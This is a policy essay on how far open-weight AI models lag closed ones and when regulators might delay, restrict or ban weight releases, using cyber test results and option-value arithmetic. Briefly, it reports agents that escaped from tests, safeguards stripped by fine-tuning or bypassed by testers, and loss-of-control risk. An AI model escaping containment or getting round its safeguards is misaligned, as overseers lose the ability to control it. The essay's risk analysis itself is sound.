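The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index for models released since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index of general ability and measures the lag in days. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does Barry's work for Epoch AI.

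| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 175 days at release |

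AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

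A single figure can hide large differences between abilities, as Lambert (2026) pointed out in April in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Kimi K3, for example, was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. British and American government testers had already tried it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. On offensive tasks, however, Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, though it beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open models. Its safeguards did not block any of this work.

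The estimates also leave out companies' unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models than the table shows.

Cost is another omission. An open-weight model can add danger by making known attacks cheaper, even if it cannot do anything new. AISI calculated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Claude. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

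### When defenders can use the time

Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders get a warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. When a closed model becomes much better at finding software flaws, its developer can offer it to software companies and security teams first. They can then search their own programs and send users fixes before an open model with the same ability comes out. AISI calls this preparation time and considers it one reason to track the lag.

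Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and defenders with access to it had less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

Five months' warning may be enough for a browser company that can update most of its users automatically. It is much less useful to a hospital with old, hard-to-update equipment, or to a small company without access to the closed model. A warning about biological weapons would have to be far longer, because new vaccines are harder to develop and distribute than software patches.

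For some attacks the lag hardly matters. Software developers often publish the corrected source code before the finished update reaches users, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Each new fix gives attackers another such opportunity, which lasts until users install the update. The months of warning that the lag provides can help only if developers use them to shorten that interval.

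Defenders also have to keep up with the number of flaws. A wave of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Earlier that month, Nathan Lambert had seen the lack of attributed attacks as a point against banning open models. He returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), where he mentions reports that emergency response teams were under strain but takes this as a sign that the system was working, with more people finding and repairing flaws. That is plausible, since a disclosure often means that a defender found the problem. However, the disclosures do not show how many of the flaws were found with open models rather than closed ones.

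Open models are now approaching more serious abilities. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model had for the first time matched Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute thinks the lag between open and closed models has broadly held since July. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest network in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in. If the lag stays about the same, an open model will probably be able to do this in the first half of 2027.

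### Small steps that add up

A developer can pass a test of marginal risk by releasing a model that is only slightly more capable than the previous open model, and the next developer can then do the same. Each release adds little risk, but after enough of them, open models may have reached a level of risk that no regulator would have accepted in one step. Wallace and colleagues warned of this at the end of their study and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

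Scores published by Edwards and Emberson show how small increases between open models can add up. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index. Stronger open models followed at 145.8, 146.5, 148.2 and 149.9, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. No step was larger than four points, and each model's margin of error overlapped with that of the model before it, so a regulator who compared only neighbouring models could have concluded every time that there was no clear difference. Yet the margins of the first and last models do not overlap, and the total rise of 9.4 points was greater than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models at the time. The scores measure general ability and not danger directly, but dangerous abilities could build up in the same way.

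Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new closed models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In July of that year, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. An open model that reaches the same level some months later may be only slightly more capable than other open models, but its developer cannot rely on the same safeguards because users can remove them.

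The ability then spreads to smaller machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have little chance of finding a model that runs on a home computer.

A regulator could stop the baseline from gradually rising by comparing every new model with what was public on a fixed date, such as the day an agreement takes effect. It would need to revise the baseline when defences improved, since an ability that is dangerous one year may be harmless once people have repaired the flaws it exploits. But it would not raise the baseline because another company had released a model. A regulator could also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold, and refuse any release above it even if a similar model is already public. That would be harder to defend,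 because the refusal might prevent very little harm.

### The benefits, and what vetted access would keep

Publishing weights also has benefits, and a fair comparison must measure them against the same baseline as the dangers. If gpt-oss added little danger because Kimi K2 was already available, it also added less benefit than it would have as the only open model. It still offered something new, because the larger version runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

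Vetted access would preserve some benefits of open weights better than others. Safety research could continue fairly well under it. Many experiments, including some by AISI's own staff, require the weights themselves, but a developer could give approved researchers a copy under contract. The researchers would need to keep the same version for years so that others could repeat their results.

Heavier restrictions would reduce outside scrutiny. With public weights, a journalist or auditor can examine a model without permission. Kapoor and colleagues argue that broad scrutiny of earlier technologies, especially by the people they harmed most, revealed problems that developers had missed. Under vetted access, someone has to choose the examiners, and a company might choose friendly ones. An independent body could choose them instead, but it would probably still favour established institutions.

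Open weights may help defenders by letting more people find and repair flaws. Zhang doubts that this will be enough, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them, and early polling suggests that experts expect attackers to have the advantage at least in the short term. Vetted access would let large software companies and security firms defend themselves while helping attackers less than open weights would. Smaller organisations might wait a long time for approval, though they would benefit when their suppliers repaired shared software.

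A clinic that runs its own copy of a model does not have to send patients' records to anyone. OpenAI expects open models to be especially useful in global health because of this privacy and their cost. Its open model gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. The clinic could still keep its records in-house if it received the weights under a vetting scheme, but not if it had to use the model through the developer's API.

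Local languages are a less obvious case. On OpenAI's multilingual test, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French but only 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. The closed o3 scored 90.6%, 86.0% and 78.0%, so the open model was further behind in Swahili and Yoruba than in French. But with open weights, local developers can improve the model themselves, even if its maker sees no profit in their language. They could do some of this through a provider's fine-tuning service, but only with the provider's approval and at its prices.

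Vetted access would do least to limit the concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developers of closed models alone decide what their models may say and do. Anyone who has a model's weights can change those limits. Open weights also let new companies build products without depending on a competitor, although only a few companies would still supply the chips. Under vetted access, the developer or a regulator would decide what models may do, and countries without leading developers would depend more on foreign ones.

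Many of these benefits do not require the most capable model. A clinic or a team working on Yoruba can do a lot with year-old open weights, and a rule that applied only to the strongest new models would not affect those. Security teams and safety researchers more often need the strongest models, but they are the easiest users for a developer to vet. Competition at the frontier would be the hardest benefit to replace, because companies limited to older open models would have trouble challenging the few that control the newest ones.

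## Irreversibility as a separate reason for caution

Nobody can recall published weights, but an estimate of marginal risk can already account for this by counting the harm people will do with them for years afterwards. Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution because a developer that will soon know more about a model's dangers may do better to wait, even when the expected benefits of publishing now exceed the expected harm. Some supporters of open weights take this argument seriously. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, open-source software for building websites, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but would still demand extraordinary evidence before blocking one.

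### The value of waiting

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a government deciding whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. If the government keeps the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it cannot get the old forest back once it is cleared. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra benefit when the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

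Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) reached the same conclusion from the case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest form of the calculation, which has two periods. A and B are the values of two possible actions in the second period, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true.

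option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The first term describes someone who learns the facts before the second period and picks the better action. The second term describes someone who learns nothing and has to pick the action that looks better on average. Option value is never negative, because a person can always ignore extra information. The value is zero if no possible discovery would change the decision.

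Economists have established the case for waiting when a choice is all or nothing, but they dispute how widely it holds for choices of degree, such as how much capital a firm should buy (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*). Publishing a particular model's weights is close to all or nothing, because once one copy is public, anyone can get one.

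### A worked example

Suppose a new model is worth 10 units to society in each of two periods if its developer publishes the weights, and 6 units if the developer offers it only over an API. The model is dangerous with probability p, and everyone finds out whether it is dangerous after the first period. A dangerous open model does 60 units of harm in each period, because nobody can withdraw it. A dangerous API model does 5 units of harm before the provider withdraws it.

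The developer could publish immediately, or it could start with an API and publish in the second period if the model proves safe:

publish now = 2 × 10 − 2 × 60p = 20 − 120p

API first = (6 − 5p) + 10(1 − p) = 16 − 15p

The two are equal when p is 4/105, or about 3.8%. Above that level of doubt, the developer should wait. The table also includes a permanent ban on publishing the weights, under which the provider keeps a safe model behind the API for both periods. The ban is worth 12 − 11p.

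| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | API first, then publish if safe | API permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| 5% | 14.0 | 15.3 | 11.5 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 14.5 | 10.9 |

When p is 5%, option value is the only reason to wait. An analyst who counted all the expected harm but ignored the better information to come would compare 10 − 60p with 6 − 5p in each period, and would favour publishing whenever p was below 4/55, about 7.3%. By Fisher's formula, someone who knows the facts in the second period can expect 9.5 units from it, while someone who doesn't can expect only 7. The option value is therefore 2.5 units, which is enough to reverse the decision.

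The 7.3% threshold would also apply to open weights if developers could recall them as completely as they can withdraw an API. Irreversibility therefore lowers the acceptable probability of danger from 7.3% to 3.8% in this example. The figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a dangerous open model did 600 units of harm per period, a developer should wait at any probability of danger above about 0.3%.

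A regulator who has made this calculation shouldn't add a further penalty for irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value corrects an analysis that ignores future information, and is not a separate benefit to add to one that already accounts for it. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. In the example, publishing immediately is the better choice at 2%.

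The example does not support a permanent ban, which is always worth less than a delay because it gives up the benefits of open weights even when the model turns out to be safe. Starting with an API and publishing the weights later resembles the tiered approach that Özcan and colleagues propose, in which a developer can release a capable model more openly after demonstrating that it is safe.

A regulator needs another argument to justify keeping the weights private permanently. One is that the tests have found the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and waiting longer would not change that. Another is that the tests were inconclusive. In the example, if more than 7.3% doubt remained after the first period, the developer should keep using the API in the second.

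### Whether anyone learns from the delay

The example assumes that a period of API use reveals everything, which is optimistic because a provider's logs don't show what attackers would do with a private copy. If testers have a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model during the first period, the break-even probability rises from 3.8% to 5%. If they learn nothing, the option value disappears and the break-even probability returns to 7.3%.

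Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption because society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, responded to an earlier version of that work and considered harms that appear only in real use. Wider adoption makes regulators more likely to discover these harms, so speeding up adoption can be better than delaying it.

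However, Gans's model also supports more caution when nobody can reverse adoption. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 60 in each period, and that benefits and harms in the second period count for a tenth less. Immediate full adoption is then the best choice in the model up to about a 28% chance of harm if regulators can reverse it, but only up to about 9.5% if they can't. Some harms of open weights appear only after release, which favours releasing them to learn about those harms, but nobody can undo the release, which favours caution.

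How much testers can learn during a delay therefore depends on whether they can study the effects of open release without releasing the weights. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar distinction. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it was closer to the biologists' research. Developers can also give copies to outside testers, or publish a smaller model first and see what people do with it, which is more like drilling a well.

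Developers need time to try to break a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, repair them and try again. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* records that OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the largest version of the language model. Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3, which may be enough to find an obvious fault but is too short for most such work.

Defenders can use a delay to prepare, even if nobody learns anything new about the model in that time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with giving a model to defenders first, and finds that the result depends on the gap between the defender's and the attacker's models, not on how capable the newest model is. Its estimates come from a panel of language models, so the numbers are weak evidence, but the reasoning applies to ordinary software repairs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends ending the head start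 when defenders have reached certain milestones, such as testing their patches and protecting important systems, rather than on a fixed date. But without a final date, a developer could keep its weights private indefinitely by never completing the work. A regulator could guard against this by setting a deadline and requiring new evidence for each extension.

### Lasting harm from withholding

Many environmental treaties apply a related idea, the precautionary principle. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Applied to open weights, the stronger version would mean that a developer would have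 to prove a model safe before publishing it.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but thinks the strong version gives no guidance, because every option usually carries risks. A government that requires long trials of a new medicine protects patients from unsafe drugs, but also lets some patients die who would have benefited from earlier approval. Taken literally, the strong version forbids both long trials and short ones.

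The same problem arises with AI in security work. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, its team first tried leading models over commercial APIs, but these refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the job with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from reaching an outside provider. If nobody had published a capable model, a safeguard meant to stop attackers would have obstructed the victim's investigation. The paper notes, though, that an organisation could keep a vetted private copy for such emergencies without the weights being public.

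The loss of competition may last longer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies for tools they can neither inspect nor adapt. It mainly objects to a permanent gap between the best closed and open models. Delaying one model by a few months is much less likely to entrench a monopoly, but repeated delays could do so if customers built their systems around whichever company was first and found it expensive to switch.

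In the example, starting with an API is 6.5 units better than publishing now when p is 10%, so the delay is a mistake only if it causes a lasting loss of more than 6.5 units. When p is 5%, a lasting loss of more than 1.25 units is enough. When there is little doubt about a model, the effect on competition can therefore easily determine which option is better.

Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) reaches a similar view of environmental policy. Neither money spent on cleaner power stations nor carbon dioxide already in the air can be recovered, so a government has to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on both sides. Sunstein made that comparison for climate change and thought it probably favoured larger cuts in emissions. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* adds that the two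 sides are often unequal, and gives the example of saving energy, which avoids the dangers of offshore drilling at no appreciable risk.

Releasing model weights seems harder to reverse than restricting them, at least when the feared harm is a biological weapon. If restrictions lead to a monopoly, governments can weaken it, for example by forcing the company to share its technology, although this can take years and may fail. Nobody can withdraw a model that helps people make such a weapon once its weights are public. The difference is much smaller for more ordinary dangers, such as fraud.

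Companies are badly placed to make this comparison. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that a developer earns subscription revenue from a closed model whether or not the restriction improves security, so it may withhold too much. A developer that wants its model to become an industry standard may publish too readily, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

### Theft and rival releases

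A developer that delays release may still lose the choice, because somebody may steal the weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief takes a dangerous model during the first period and makes it public in the second. The break-even probability then rises from 3.8% to 4.0%. Even a 50% chance of theft raises it only to 5.3%, because the delay still avoids the harm of the first period and leaves a fair chance of avoiding the rest. The risk of theft is therefore a weak reason to publish immediately, and requiring good security during the delay is a better response to it.

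A rival's release can weaken the case for waiting more, since it may come before the developer has learned anything. If a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model at the start of the first period, waiting prevents no harm and loses 4 units of benefit. With a 50% chance of this, the developer should wait only if p is above 7.6%, and with a 90% chance, only if p is above 38%. These thresholds are slightly biased towards publication, because they were calculated as if a second open model would be as useful as the first.

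The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a group of countries than for a single company. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, an economic study of the precautionary principle, explains why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or in response to a global pollution problem. A developer that waits bears the burden itself, while much of the benefit goes to others and disappears if a competitor publishes. An international agreement could make waiting worthwhile by reducing the chance of a rival release, provided it covered the countries whose companies were close to the same capability.

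Even within an agreement, some attackers would find substitutes sooner than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models a case in which well-funded attackers obtain an equivalent model by theft, distillation or a foreign release before ordinary defenders do. Withholding the weights then gives those attackers an advantage. A head start for selected defenders may not help much. If those defenders take two years on average to install their protections and attackers find a substitute in three months on average, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

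The paper also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start before publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges the author chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32% of cases. Still, publication at some point was best in most combinations. Permanent control did best where many unskilled attackers would use an open model and sophisticated attackers were slow to find a substitute.

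### Rules for weights that are already public

Option value is a reason to restrict a model's weights only before they are released. Once the weights are public, a regulator can no longer keep open the choice of whether to release them, and must judge any further restriction by the harm it can still prevent.

Compulsory custody would achieve almost nothing at that point. A custodian can control a model only if it holds every copy, and popular models have spread too far for that. AI Frontiers reported in August 2025 that developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. If a government ordered Alibaba to hand over its weights, people could still use all of these versions.

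National laws have even less effect on copies abroad. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out, American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services give its authorities no power to recall copies in other countries. An international agreement would extend the same rules to more countries, but inspectors would still have no practical way to find a file on a private hard drive.

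An agreement with a compute cap could still require companies that host public models to keep logs and screen requests, or to stop offering a particular model. These requirements would matter most for models as large as Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

The parties could also limit large-scale further training, as Scher and colleagues propose. This could prevent someone from turning an old public model into a much more capable one, but it would not prevent most tampering, which takes very little computation.

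The rules could have the most effect on new releases, because before publication a regulator can still require tests, a delay or custody of the weights. If it delays a safe model by mistake, it can correct this by allowing the release, but it has no similar way to correct a mistaken approval. Substantially more capable versions of models that are already public should fall under the same rules, since the old weights do not give people the new abilities.

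The timing of an agreement matters for the same reason. If governments announced a cap a year before it took effect, developers with models above it would have a strong incentive to publish the weights first, and the agreement could never recover those copies. The parties could prevent this by suspending new releases above the proposed cap while they negotiated. The suspension would need to be short because it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

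## Proportionality and the same safety standard for both kinds of release

A regulator that can still restrict a release needs a standard for deciding when to do so. The main argument for being stricter with open weights holds every model to the same standard, the amount of residual risk that society tolerates. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the safeguards that will still work. Publishing the weights disables some safeguards, so an open model reaches the tolerated level at a lower capability than a model behind an API, and the same standard therefore gives it a lower capability limit.

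### How one standard gives two limits

A simple formula shows how this works:

residual risk = hazard × (1 − share of risk removed by safeguards)

Hazard here means the harm people would do with the model if it had no safeguards, beyond what they could already do without it. Suppose society tolerates a residual risk of 1. If API safeguards remove 90% of the risk, a provider may offer a model with a hazard of up to 10. If the safeguards built into the weights remove only 20%, a developer may publish a model with a hazard of up to 1.25. A company could sell API access to a model with a hazard of 5, because the residual risk would be 0.5, but it could not publish the weights, because the residual risk would be 4.

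| Risk removed by API safeguards | Highest hazard over an API | Highest hazard with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The gap between the limits depends heavily on how well the API safeguards work. If they remove only 50% of the risk, the limit is 2 for API release and 1.25 for open weights, so the company may not release the model with a hazard of 5 in either form. A careless provider whose only safeguards are those that would survive publication is not entitled to a higher limit than an open-weight developer.

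Better built-in safeguards would also narrow the gap. If filtering dangerous biology out of the training data removed 60% of the biological risk, even after tampering, the open-weight limit for biology would rise to 2.5, while the limit for hacking would not change.

Overestimating safeguards increases the residual risk more at the higher API limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates a residual risk of 1 and believes that an API provider's safeguards remove 90% of the risk when they remove only 80%. It will permit a hazard of 10, and the residual risk will be 2, twice the tolerated level. If it believes that an open model's safeguards remove 20% of the risk when they remove only 10%, the residual risk will be 1.125. A regulator that gives API providers a much higher limit therefore has to check their safeguards closely.

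Common tests can make safeguards look better than they are. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider closes the account after the first blocked attempt, and the attacker cannot open another, the chance falls to 10%. Much of the protection therefore comes from closing accounts quickly.

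The API limit should also account for theft. If there is a 10% chance that a thief will publish the weights, which would leave only the built-in safeguards in place, keeping the model behind an API removes 83% of the risk on average. The limit then falls from 10 to about 5.9.

The most debatable premise is that society should tolerate the same residual risk from both kinds of release. People accept more risk from activities that bring larger benefits, and an API cannot provide all the benefits of open weights. If the extra benefits justified a residual risk of 2, the open-weight limit would rise to 2.5. But the benefits would have to justify a residual risk of 8 before a developer could publish the weights of a model as hazardous as one behind a 90% effective API. If the API were only 50% effective, they would have to justify a residual risk of 1.6.

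Regulators have little evidence for any of these figures. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none. Tests of API safeguards usually measure how often attacks succeed, not how much harm the safeguards prevent. Regulators could therefore start every developer at the lower limit and let API providers earn a higher one by proving that their controls work.

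### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, develops frontier open-weight models. In November 2026, it endorsed much of this reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier. It recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

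A closed developer can judge a model as customers will use it, with its refusals and monitoring. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to consider the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning. Publishing the weights gives them to such groups as well as to ordinary users. Ordinary users who cannot remove the safeguards themselves can download a version from a professional team that has removed them.

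Under the framework, developers set the threshold by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that was too dangerous a year earlier might therefore be acceptable once defences have improved. Tse and colleagues also think thresholds could rise if the open-source community proves good at finding threats. But they give no figure for how much lower the open-weight threshold should be and leave it to overall judgement, so two developers could follow the same advice and set very different thresholds. They also do not settle whose defences count when people in every country can download the model.

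Developers then place each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Uses staged release, vetted or gated access, or an API while it evaluates publication |
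| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of biological or hacking ability | Suspends the release |

The rules for open-weight and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. Developers of closed models can manage moderate risks with controls that are lost once weights are published, so Tse and colleagues ask open-weight developers to choose a release channel that preserves some of those controls. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend it, and hosting platforms and other defenders have to respond.

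How much testing a model needs depends partly on how it compares with closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continued monitoring, while a model well below them can have a simplified evaluation. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests when they change the form of release, so a good result for the API version would not be enough to justify publishing the weights.

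Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first gave only to security partners, as their example of a staged release. They write that Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Their source is Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it is better evidence of the company's plan than of what the evaluations found.

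Under the framework, full release would have been appropriate only if GLM-5.3 posed an acceptable risk without its safeguards. Outside testers easily got past those safeguards and found that the model could complete multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. Z.ai may have thought the added risk was small because other models had similar abilities, but the framework contains no test results to support placing GLM-5.3 in the green zone. The company followed the recommended sequence of steps, but it is doubtful that the last step met the recommended standard.

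### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Tse and colleagues do not count loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, among the risks that publication increases. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release, and they plan to add it if such evidence appears. Developers should still suspend a model that crosses the general red line for loss of control, but the framework gives no specific reason to draw that line lower for open weights.

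The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this position, since agents using closed models escaped from tests as Kimi K3 did. But the incidents mainly show that both kinds of model can misbehave. They show less about containment after release, which is harder when nobody can shut down every copy of the model.

Tse and colleagues use this same loss of control by the developer to justify a lower threshold for misuse, and it seems relevant here too. There may be no evidence yet because no model has been capable enough for the difference to matter. Leaving loss of control out is reasonable given the evidence in 2026, but a regulator deciding on much stronger models shouldn't assume that the risk is equal for both kinds of release.

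### Suitable, necessary and balanced

When a model exceeds the limit, the government still has to choose a restriction. European Union law requires EU measures to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a proportionate measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A measure is suitable if it consistently pursues a legitimate aim and does at least something to achieve it. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

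Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the European AI Office, apply these requirements to safety testing. They compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which sections of code contain the flaws. This is unrealistic, but a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. BountyBench is closer to the work of human experts and costs more. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

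A regulator could start with the cheap test and require the others only if the model passes or the result is unclear. That would spare the developers of weak models most of the expense. With open weights, though, testers would have to remove the model's refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Mougan and colleagues mention open-source availability as an early sign of risk that can help regulators choose a test before they have better information. They would also judge the burden of testing in light of the provider's size, its release strategy and how far the provider is responsible for its own constraints. A small university team would then have a stronger case for a lighter burden than a large company that left its testing until the week before launch. Where the danger remains uncertain, they recommend progressively more demanding tests until evaluators are confident enough in their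 estimate, which they consider consistent with the precautionary principle.

The same requirements can help a government decide on a delay. A delay is suitable only if it slows dangerous users or gives other people time to prepare. Under its baseline assumptions, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* estimates that withholding a model would slow ordinary defenders more than well-funded attackers. The attackers would need an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, and the defenders would need 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one.

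Publishing the model immediately would therefore help the remaining 39% of well-funded attackers and 50% of defenders, as well as nearly all opportunistic attackers, who rarely have another source. These rates are assumed, but they suggest that a one-year delay is better suited to stopping a novice from making a pathogen than to stopping state espionage.

A delay is unnecessary if nobody will use the time to test the model, repair it or strengthen defences. If someone will, a short delay can be proportionate even when the evidence of danger is weak, because it keeps the release decision open while they learn more. Extensions are harder to justify, since the burden on legitimate users grows and the easiest tests are already complete.

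A complete ban is unnecessary if vetted users can work with the model at little extra risk. For the most dangerous models, these users should probably work on the developer's or a custodian's servers to prevent leaks. Whether this arrangement is proportionate depends on who gets approved and how long approval takes. A scheme that admitted only large companies from a few countries would preserve far fewer benefits than one that also admitted universities, hospitals and small security teams.

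### When a government should block a release

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, proposes a demanding test for prohibition in *Responsibility follows control*. Buytaert would consider blocking a release only if safeguards in products and rules about their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The government would then need clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

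- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people can already use?
- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or distribution channel?

Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties or comparable damage to society, so ordinary fraud would not count. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model made such harm much easier, but thought one eventually would.

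This test covers most of what proportionality requires. A ban is unnecessary if product safeguards would be enough, and unsuitable if people would get the model elsewhere. But the test does not directly account for the harm a ban would do. A government should also consider whether legitimate users would lose something important that vetted access could not replace.

It is reasonable to demand clear evidence for a permanent ban, but too strict to demand it for a delay of a few months, because the purpose of the delay may be to gather that evidence. The comparison with closed models also has to take those models' safeguards into account.

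A government acting alone will find it hard to answer yes to the second question if foreign developers have similar models ready.

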